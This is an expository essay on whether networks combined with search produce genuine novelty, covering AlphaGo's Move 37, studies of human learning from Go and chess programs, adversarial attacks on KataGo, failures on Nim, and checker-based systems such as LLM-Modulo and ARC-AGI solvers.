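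The program's discoveries included new corner sequences. Go players memorize many standard exchanges of moves in a corner, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several human joseki by itself during the first run. After 10 hours, the corner move it played most often was weak. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player takes the corner by placing a stone three lines from each edge. Professionals play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a variation they had not known.

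An earlier version of AlphaGo had already changed the same joseki. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that professionals considered the 3-3 invasion a mistake early in the game because the textbook moves secured the corner but gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo played the invasion early and left out the last few exchanges of the textbook sequence. This made its corner a little less secure but gave the opponent much less influence outside. At least one professional had tried the idea in an official game by April 2017.

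Much of what the programs found was a rearrangement of familiar moves, which could be called blending, though that description fits the older AlphaGo better than AlphaGo Zero, which had no human sequences to blend. The chess version of AlphaZero had none either, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network's internal numbers. Through self-play, the programs rediscovered much of what people knew about these games and also made new discoveries.

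### Move 37

The best-known example of machine novelty is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move was a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo, which won the game.

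Google's own account, from the days after the match, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. This number measures how unusual the move was for people, not how good it was or how confident AlphaGo was in it. The account gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which won him that game, so a person played an equally improbable move in the same week.

AlphaGo could estimate such a number because part of it had learned to predict expert moves. If the search used roughly this figure as the move's prior, it was strongly biased against the move at first. Under AlphaZero's selection rule, a search can run 10,000 simulations or more before it first tries a move with that prior. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialized chips and had two hours for the game, so it could search much more than AlphaGo Zero did in 0.4 seconds.

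Once the search had tried the move, the move's low prior probability did almost nothing to make the search try it again. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that the move must have had a very high value to overcome that low probability. The value came from a value network, which estimated who would win from the resulting position, and from a faster, cruder program that played the game out to the end. The search averaged these results over many continuations and kept returning to the move because the results were good.

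DeepMind had trained that value network on games AlphaGo played against itself. So the network trained on human games rated the move very unlikely, but the evaluation, which came largely from self-play, outweighed that rating. The first view expects novelty to arise this way. It is less clear that search took the system beyond both of its networks, since the value network may have recognized the position as good because it resembled positions from self-play.

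Move 37 is also only one move, and AlphaGo might have won without it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) gives some reason to think the move was sound. It analyzed the game with KataGo, a newer Go program, which would have played one other exchange first and then the same move. Soundness matters because, as Hassabis notes in a comment published by Google Arts & Culture, anyone can play an original move in Go by playing at random, and a move is creative only if it also works.

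### Measuring the novelty

Two studies measured novelty across many games or concepts. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for it indirectly, in the moves professional Go players made after AlphaGo. They collected 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021 and scored each one by having KataGo compare the chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's own preferred move. By this measure, professionals improved little for 66 years, then sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and strong programs became available.

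To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen before in their records. This move naturally comes later as the records grow, and for decades it did, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier. These new moves also got better. Before 2016 they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards they scored 0.09 points lower.

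The obvious explanation is that professionals memorized the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had left all earlier games behind, so players could hardly have memorized the right answers, but they had improved here too.
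- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. These replies also got better.

So players seem to have learned something more general from the programs than a list of moves. That is hard to explain if the programs had only combined ideas that professionals already had in a form they could use. The evidence is indirect, though. The study compares players before and after a date, and some of the gain could come from having a practice partner that is always available and shows how bad each mistake is. KataGo also belongs to the same family of programs that players were learning from, so it would tend to give them higher scores for adopting that family's habits, good or bad.

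In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead examined the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for a chess position. They defined a concept as a direction in the space of these numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that the search selected with an inferior line from the same search tree. They looked for a direction that used as few of the numbers as possible and along which each position in the selected line scored higher than the corresponding position in the inferior line.

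This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar to people. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on example positions, which removed 97.6% of them. They then discarded 27.1% of the remaining directions because these were no easier to rebuild from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games.

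Finally, they tested the concepts on four of the world's best grandmasters. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreats the bishop. Several moves later it gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. This is normally a poor trade, but it works here because the advanced pawn has left the enemy king exposed. The grandmaster who saw this puzzle had chosen a natural developing move.

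The study had four participants and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves in general. The novelty test also has a weakness, because it compares human and machine games using AlphaZero's own internal numbers, and a network trained on AlphaZero's games may well represent those games in more detail than human ones.

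A sceptic could still see the novelty in these findings as recombination. Schut and colleagues say that the individual elements of the plans were often known in other contexts, and that AlphaZero's way of combining them was the surprise. But AlphaZero had not learned those elements from human games. And since the researchers found the concepts in the network's internal numbers, at least some of the new knowledge had evidently passed from the search into the network.

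### Interpolation, extrapolation and invention

*Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) recounts a 2023 talk at MIT in which DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis described three tiers of creativity in AI: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Uzwyshyn summarizes interpolation as working within existing data, extrapolation as going beyond familiar patterns while keeping to the rules of the field, and invention as creating a new field or way of thinking. Move 37 belongs to the second tier because it was new to people but followed the rules of Go.

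Hassabis uses "extrapolation" to mean roughly what people who raise the interpolation objection say a network can't do, which has nothing to do with convex hulls. In his view, AlphaGo therefore refutes the objection as applied to the whole system. He doesn't think AlphaGo reached the top tier. In March 2026 he called Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential and wrote that true invention would mean inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

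In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis proposes another test: training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He kept to the same ranking in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said AlphaGo's strategies were the novel ideas he had been waiting for before applying AI to science, but that there are levels of creativity above them.

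The ranking limits what the Go results can prove. AlphaGo's designers supplied the game, the legal moves and the definition of winning. No rule defines which games are elegant, so a program that invents games would need some other way to score its attempts. But a plan can be dangerous without reaching the top tier. Someone who finds an unexpected way to break into a computer network works within that network's existing rules, much as AlphaGo worked within the rules of Go.

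### What the network's rating includes

The network had spent 40 days learning to imitate the results of searches, so its Elo rating of 3,055 without search already includes a good deal of what search had found. That rating was only 89 points below that of AlphaGo Fan, a complete system with search that ran on 176 graphics chips. At that gap, the network should win about 37% of their games. The other 2,130 points in the full system's rating measure only what five more seconds of search add to a network already trained on the results of earlier searches.

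The tournament included no network that had never learned from search and also played without it. The human-trained network comes closest, but Silver and colleagues rated it only in combination with search. A network trained without search need not be weak. AlphaGo Fan's move-choosing network improved on its human training by playing games without search and adjusting its parameters according to who won. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search in total. The total is probably more than 2,130 points, since search also helped in training, but this is an inference.

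The correction supports the first view in one way and complicates it in another. Search becomes more important, because it contributed to the training as well as to the play. But the line between the network and the system becomes less sharp, since a network can absorb much of what a search finds and then play it without searching. Researchers have since taken this much further in chess. Someone who says that networks can't produce strategies beyond human data would have to explain how this one did. If they answer that its training data contained those strategies, that data came from the loop, so the objection no longer shows a limit on the system that produced it.

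Search can make a network far stronger, but the result still depends heavily on how good the network is. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same collection of self-play games and gave each the same search. The system with AlphaGo Zero's network design was rated about 1,200 points higher than the one with the older AlphaGo's design.

### Whether self-play only filled in the space

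A sceptic could also reply that playing 29 million games covers the space of Go positions so thoroughly that every new position lies between positions from those games. On this argument, even AlphaGo Zero only interpolates, and its novelty comes from having a much bigger data set than any person has.

This can't be literally true. AlphaGo Zero's games could last at most 722 moves, so 29 million of them contain at most 21 billion positions. Each search added up to 1,600 more, for a total of about $3 \times 10^{13}$. Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at $10^{170}$, so the program saw fewer than one in $10^{156}$ of them. Shin and colleagues found that even professional games between humans nearly always become unique by move 21, which means that most of a game of Go takes place in positions nobody has seen before.

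The sceptic can fall back on the looser sense of interpolation. Sensible games would reach almost none of those $10^{170}$ positions. If the positions they do reach lie on a much smaller surface, a few billion examples may be enough to put a similar one near each of them. The finished network may well interpolate in this sense, and the Elo figures don't rule it out.

But it doesn't explain where the examples came from. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and a system that could only blend its earliest games would have stayed close to them. AlphaGo Zero improved because each round of search and scoring gave the next network better examples. Each network may have only interpolated within its own training set, but over many rounds the whole system progressed from random play to corner sequences that professionals had never seen.

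The objection holds against the whole system only if it means that the system can't go beyond the data it will eventually generate for itself. This is true, but it no longer rules out any particular strategy. A sceptic can still reasonably doubt whether every good strategy can be reached through a series of small improvements. In Go, every game has a winner, so even a slightly better way of playing wins slightly more games, and training can build on it. Training has much less to build on when a strategy helps only once all of its parts are in place.

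AlphaGo Zero's training may contain a small example. A ladder is a sequence in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and whether it works can depend on a single stone in the far corner. Human beginners learn about ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training, which surprised its designers. One possible reason is that following a ladder only partway has no benefit, so a program that improves in small steps gets little reward until it can follow the chase nearly to the end.

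## The view that the whole system inherits its network's limits

AlphaGo Zero eventually learned ladders, but a similar program remained unreliable at them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders, although it could beat top professionals. Ladders leave the players almost no choice of moves, and ELF OpenGo's search used the exact rules of Go, so following a ladder to its end should have been easy. Evidently, search does not always correct a weakness in the network.

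People who think the whole system inherits its network's limits can argue that a practical search depends heavily on the network. The search mostly explores moves that the policy prior favors, and it judges most of the positions it reaches by the value estimate. The rules correct the network only when a line of play reaches the end of the game, which few lines do. If the prior and the value estimate are both wrong about some kind of position, the search has almost nothing to correct them with. People who hold this view accept that search adds a great deal of strength, as AlphaGo Zero's Elo gap shows, but they claim it does so only in positions the network handles reasonably well.

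The earlier example of two moves shows how the two kinds of error combine. Move B had a prior of 0.01 and a value of 0.50, and the search found it after about 190 simulations. If the network wrongly put B's value at −0.50, the search would still try B after about 190 simulations, but it wouldn't try B again until about simulation 6,800, so a search of 1,600 simulations would visit B only once. Training on those visit counts would push B's prior down from 0.01 towards 0.0006, so the cycle meant to improve the network would make this error worse.

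### What search contributed to MuZero

Experiments can partly show how much a search depends on its network. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests altered versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. It scores each version on a scale from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for the full program.

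| Version of MuZero | Median score |
|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead to produce training targets | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search only to choose moves in training games | 66.7% |
| Full search for both, but none when tested | 90.3% |
| Full search for both and when tested | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, where it produced better targets and more useful games to learn from. That fits the first view. But after training, search added only about ten points, and a larger search often didn't help. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline. Only small-board Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time.

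In another test they replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which examines every move in turn and ignores the prior. They also gave it an exact simulator of each task, so the program used only the network's value estimate. Performance collapsed. With five simulations in Sokoban, the program tries each of the five possible actions once and takes the one with the highest estimated value. This did much worse than following the prior with no search.

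Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the network's value errors are largest after unlikely moves, because such moves were rare in training. A search that picks the highest-valued move of all those available will therefore tend to pick one the network has overvalued. The prior can keep the search from finding a good move, but it also keeps the search away from positions the network misjudges. Exploring more widely helps only if the system can evaluate the positions it reaches.

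The test most relevant to the interpolation objection used Minipacman, a small version of Pac-Man. Agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes had to play in mazes of a different kind. With MuZero's learned model, search improved their scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, but with more simulations the scores dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, search helped somewhat more. Even then, the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

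Hamrick and colleagues argue from these results that if the policy and value estimates don't generalize to a new situation, search can't compensate for their errors, even with a perfect model of the situation. If the estimates do generalize, it is unclear whether the system needs to plan with a model to generalize.

The mazes and the breadth-first test support the first half of the dilemma well. The second half is weaker, because generalization is a matter of degree. A Go network can judge new positions fairly well and still gain a lot from search, and Go was one of the tasks where search at test time mattered. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many of the popular test tasks require little sophisticated reasoning.

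Two of these researchers later obtained better results on new levels with a different team. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested it on unseen levels. It scored 0.50 out of 1, compared with 0.36 for a similar agent with no model or planning. An agent that learned a model but never planned with it scored 0.45, so most of the gain came from what the network learned by predicting. Also training the network to predict its own future internal states raised MuZero's score to 0.64.

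New goals were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues trained MuZero on 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded in 77.2% of attempts. On tasks it had not trained on, it succeeded in 17.7% of attempts, while the agent without planning succeeded in 10.8%. Planning helped in both experiments, but the larger differences came from how the researchers trained the network and how much the test differed from the training.

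### A strategy that beats KataGo

One could reply that MuZero's networks in these tests were small and that a very strong network would have no such gaps. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, is a good test of this reply. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

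The adversary's network started from random parameters and learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about passing and trained again.

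The second adversary found a strategy called the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, which usually decides the game. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the ring.

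The adversary beats KataGo at every level of search that Wang and colleagues tried, even though human amateurs beat the adversary easily. A visit in this table is one simulation.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, it takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The figures for the two largest searches come from only 50 games each, but there is little doubt that the adversary usually wins.

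KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so it would find the capture if it followed the right line far enough. Until it does, every estimate in the tree comes from the same network. Averaging thousands of estimates removes errors that vary randomly from one position to the next, but not an error that all the positions share. This is probably why even a large amount of search helps little here.

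The weakness is also easy for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the adversary's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online without help from a computer. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a game against a professional hopeless.

These results support the second view, because KataGo kept a blind spot from its network, but they are also evidence for the first. The adversary, itself a network inside a search loop, found the cyclic attack without starting from any examples of it. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. An AI system can apparently find a new way to beat a much stronger opponent without being good at the game in general. This matters for arguments about danger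 because an attacker may need only one strategy that works.

### Defensive training

In December 2022 KataGo's developers changed its training so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo soon learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

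Attacks on KataGo continued to succeed over the next year and a half. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that a retrained adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the strongest KataGo from the end of 2023. KataGo's developer then added positions from the new attacks to its training. The researchers trained another adversary, which induced a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

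Tseng and colleagues also built two defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and the adversary against each other over nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries except when it used very little search, but the last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took about a quarter as much computing as training the final KataGo.

The second defence was a different kind of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small neighborhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make a large ring hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but it lost 78% of games to a cyclic attack at 65,536 visits. They also mention another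 group's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust but still vulnerable.

This is roughly what the looser sense of interpolation predicts. Training on examples of an attack protects KataGo against that attack and close variations, but an attack using a ring of a different size, or with different stones inside it, can still work. These variations look almost the same to a person, and Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against them. KataGo seems to have learned many specific dangerous shapes but not the general fact that an opponent can surround and capture a ring.

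However, the defences made search more useful. The attackers' project page *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the win rate of the adversary that had won 65% of games fell to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another page, *Iterated adversarial training*, describes a new adversary that played the KataGo from the last of the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when KataGo used 4,096. The undefended KataGo, also using 4,096 visits, had lost 97% of games to the original adversary. Search seems to be much better at correcting a network that is somewhat wrong about a position than one that is completely wrong. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully.

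### Parity in the game of Nim

Beating KataGo took an opponent trained to find its weakness, but AlphaZero's method runs into trouble in ordinary positions of Nim, a much simpler game. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Perfect play means leaving an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one under another. From heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, for example, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The two 5s cancel out, and the remaining heaps of 1, 3 and 2 (01, 11 and 10 in binary) have two 1s in each column.

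Parity, meaning whether the number of 1s is odd or even, is poorly suited to blending. Removing a single counter always turns a position that is lost for the player to move into one that is won, so the positions most similar to a lost position all have the opposite value. Covering part of the board also removes every clue about who is winning, whereas half of a Go or chess board usually gives some indication.

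Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network correctly identified the winning player in about 90% of positions with five heaps, somewhat over 60% with six, and about half with seven, which is no better than chance. With seven heaps, the policy network chose winning moves hardly more often than a random player would. From the seven-heap starting position, the search did not identify any of the three winning moves after more than 4 million simulations.

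The program also made an error with five heaps, in the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. Its network gave a prior of 97.4% to taking 8 counters from the last heap, which loses. The value estimate correctly rated that move as very bad, which favored trying other moves. But the visit shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the search tried the winning move just once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in more than 4 million. If that first try had returned a good value, the selection rule would have chosen the move again right away. So the value estimate was presumably wrong about the winning move, and the move's tiny prior then kept the search from checking it again, as with the misjudged move B.

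The whole five-heap game has only 3,840 positions, and simple code could find the right move in all of them with far less computation than the search used. More simulations can sometimes correct errors of this kind. In one position with six heaps, the winning move received only three of the first 1,024 simulations, but its share rose to more than half after 65,536 simulations and 99% after 4 million.

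Two further experiments suggest that the problem is the combination of networks and parity. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stored each position separately, the program chose winning moves in five-heap Nim about twice as often. When they kept the network but gave each player separate heaps, so that parity no longer mattered, the program learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

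They used a small network and at most 100 simulations per move in training, and they don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. Building the column rule into the network would make the problem easy. As with Marcus's odd numbers, the network's design partly determines where it fails. The weakness also appears in chess, where the networks are much larger. Zhou and Riis describe a game in which Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves after examining more than a million positions. They note that conventional chess engines, which don't use a policy prior to choose what to examine, usually find such a mate almost instantly.

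### Practice on strange positions

Chess players have long collected puzzles that people can solve and computers can't. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on two small sets of them. With a million simulations per position, it solved about 12% of one set and 4% of the other. The second set included a position composed by the physicist Roger Penrose. The position is a draw with correct play, but AlphaZero's network rated it a win for White, and its search changed this to a loss.

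The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its scores rose to 76% and 96%, and more exploration during training raised them to 94% and 100%. So AlphaZero could learn to play these positions, and it had failed at first because its own games never led to anything like them.

AlphaZero did better on new positions when they were similar to those it had trained on. After training on a random part of the second set, it solved 88% of the rest. But when it trained on variations of one Penrose position and faced variations of another, it solved only 12%. KataGo showed the same pattern, which limits the remedy because someone has to know in advance which kinds of strange position will matter.

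Zahavy and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. They trained a team of ten players within one network and rewarded most of them for placing their pieces differently from their teammates, reasoning that players with different habits should have different blind spots. The team solved more puzzles, including two notoriously hard Penrose positions, than a single AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. In matches against AlphaZero, the team's best player was about 30 Elo points stronger, and choosing the player with the best record in each opening raised the advantage to 50.

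The team's results also show that the program can find a solution without selecting it. On most of the puzzle sets, at least one player found the solution much more often than the program selected it. The program had to choose between its players using the values and visit counts from their own searches, and a player's search can strongly favor a wrong answer. More varied proposals therefore give the system more correct answers to choose from, but it loses some of the benefit if its evaluator can't pick them out.

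### When the checker makes mistakes

When an evaluator is imperfect, most of the solutions it accepts can be wrong. Suppose that a language model proposes 100,000 solutions to a hard problem and 0.1% of them are correct. The evaluator accepts every correct solution, but it also accepts 1% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). It therefore accepts all 100 correct solutions and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the 1,099 accepted solutions are correct.

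In general, if a fraction $p$ of the proposals are correct and the false-positive rate is $f$, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + f(1-p)}$$

The number of proposals doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more of them won't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. With an exact checker, $f$ is zero and every accepted answer is correct, however rarely the model gets one right. A bad network can then only make the system slow or leave it without an answer. With the imperfect checker, a bad network also makes the system's answers unreliable. If the model improved until 10% of its proposals were correct, 92% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be correct.

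A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, both accept only one wrong answer in 10,000, and about 91% of the answers that pass both are correct. If the second checker accepts exactly the same wrong answers as the first, the share stays at 9%. Asking one network to judge its own work repeatedly may be closer to the second case, because it can make the same mistake every time. KataGo's search has a similar problem, since all its estimates of a ring come from one network.

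The calculation assumes that wrong proposals are typical ones, but a search looks for whatever scores highest, which tends to make the errors worse. Breadth-first search went wrong this way in Sokoban. KataGo's adversary did something similar deliberately, steering games towards positions where KataGo's evaluation was badly wrong.

### What it would cost to search without limit

Supporters of the first view can reply that these errors are temporary, because tree search with exact rules converges on perfect play given unlimited search, whatever its network's faults. This is correct, and the falling win rates against KataGo are consistent with it. A limit on how much the system can search is also different from a limit on what it could ever find.

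But the amount of search needed can be enormous. Increasing KataGo's search from 1 million to 10 million visits per move reduced the adversary's win rate by ten percentage points. If every further tenfold increase did the same, KataGo would need more than a billion visits per move to win half its games, and each move would take about a week. This estimate is rough because each win rate comes from only 50 games.

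Searching without a network's guidance doesn't solve the problem either. If a trap is ten moves deep and each position has 200 legal moves, there are about $10^{23}$ possible lines, which would take around a trillion years to search at 10 million an hour. The best conventional methods for skipping irrelevant lines can reduce that number to roughly its square root, but the search would still take about four years, and some traps are much deeper than ten moves.

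More search doesn't always improve play. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on Go endgames. On a set of 22 hard problems, KataGo's strong network chose a winning move 62% of the time by itself and 77% of the time with 100 visits. As the search increased towards 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. It rated the winning and losing moves similarly high, so more visits gave it little basis for choosing between them.

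The exact solver that Husna and Müller used can handle Go endgames with solutions more than 60 moves long, but only when safe stones divide the board into separate fights that it can analyze one at a time. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* examines 83 full-board problems in which solvers determined whether a particular group of stones could survive. Such problems become manageable when the search can ignore most of the board, and marking the relevant part by hand requires knowledge of Go. Solvers can therefore find exact answers with far less than unlimited search, but only for problems whose structure lets them exclude almost everything from the search.

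## The view that hybrid systems confirm the limits of networks alone

Some sceptics welcome the success of systems that combine networks with search, because they take the need for search as evidence that networks alone only interpolate. Marcus, Chollet and Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, hold versions of this view but differ about what engineers have to add to networks.

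### What the sceptics would add

Marcus wants to add classical AI. In January 2018, a month after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, he published a reply called *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. DeepMind had presented the program as learning from scratch, but Marcus pointed out that its programmers had written the tree search themselves, so AlphaZero never had to learn it. He therefore saw the program's success as a success for a hybrid. In July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he extended this to language models that write and run code. Whatever the model writes, an ordinary interpreter executes it by exact rules, so the combination is partly a classical system. ("Neurosymbolic" is the usual name for such combinations.)

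Kambhampati's proposal is narrower. He thinks language models should suggest plans and something else should check them. He and his colleagues described this arrangement, which he calls LLM-Modulo, in their 2024 paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Working alone, GPT-4 produced correct plans only about 12% of the time, averaged over several kinds of planning problem. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model writes a plan and checkers test it for faults, such as a step that picks up a block while another block is sitting on it. The program then adds the faults to the prompt and has the model write a new plan. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems and 70% of a set of package-delivery problems.

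The loop did much worse, solving only about 10% of the block problems, when the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words. The checker worked as well as before, because renaming things doesn't change which plans are valid, but GPT-4 hardly ever proposed a plan worth correcting. The exact checker didn't make GPT-4 any better at coming up with plans, as people who think a system inherits its network's limits would expect.

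Kambhampati's group found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, solved about 98% of the ordinary block problems and 53% of the renamed ones without an outside checker. He has since suggested that training a model against verified answers builds some of the checker's work into the network. He still recommends an outside checker because the model's plans aren't guaranteed to be correct and it did far worse on problems that needed long plans.

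Chollet proposes that the system write a new program for each new problem. In his account, a language model stores a huge number of small programs, each of which turns one kind of input into one kind of output, and it responds to a prompt by fetching one that fits. When none fits, the system has to assemble a new program by trying different combinations of pieces from old ones. In June 2024 he told Patel that he expected a search over programs to work, with one network suggesting the next piece and another judging whether the program so far looked promising. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compare the network's role to a map of the Paris metro. Distances on the map give a traveller a quick, rough idea of which way to go, so they don't have to consider every route.

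The search needs this help because there are so many possible programs. *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a review of research on Chollet's puzzles, mentions a programming language for them with 160 basic functions, and there are about 105 billion ways to chain five of these together. If a network narrows each choice to five functions, only 3,125 chains are left. But the right function has to be among the five at every step. If the network includes it 90% of the time, the right program is among those chains for only about 59% of puzzles. So in Chollet's design, too, the network's errors limit what a short search can find.

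### Chollet's puzzles

In 2019, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to test the ability he thinks networks lack. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by letting every object fall to the bottom or deleting everything except the largest shape. The test-taker gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the right result, cell by cell.

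The grids measure at most 30 by 30 and use ten colors. The puzzles require only what a young child knows about objects, counting and simple geometry. Each has a different rule, so memorizing old solutions shouldn't help much. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

Language models scored very low at first, with GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. But the winner of the first competition in 2020 scored 19% with a brute-force search over programs that used no language model, and Knoop and Chollet think this basic method could reach at least 50%.

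The best evidence from this period for the view is an experiment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and used ordinary code to find the ones that reproduced the example grids. This system scored 43%, though the 5% score may come from a different selection of puzzles. The network hadn't changed, so the gain came from writing many programs and testing them exactly.

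However, the score rose by only a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled. Knoop and Chollet estimated that reaching the 85% needed to win the prize would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle, which implies a gain of less than three percentage points per doubling.

Greenblatt's check could also establish only whether a program fit the examples. Suppose that in every example the tallest shape is also the only red one, and it disappears. A program that deletes the tallest shape and a program that deletes the red shape both pass, but in the test grid these may be two different shapes. Choosing the rule the puzzle's designer intended therefore depends on the network or on some preference for simple programs.

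### The o3 result

In December 2024, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the competition, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles when it drew 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% when it drew 1,024. These runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle at prices OpenAI set later, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle to solve them.

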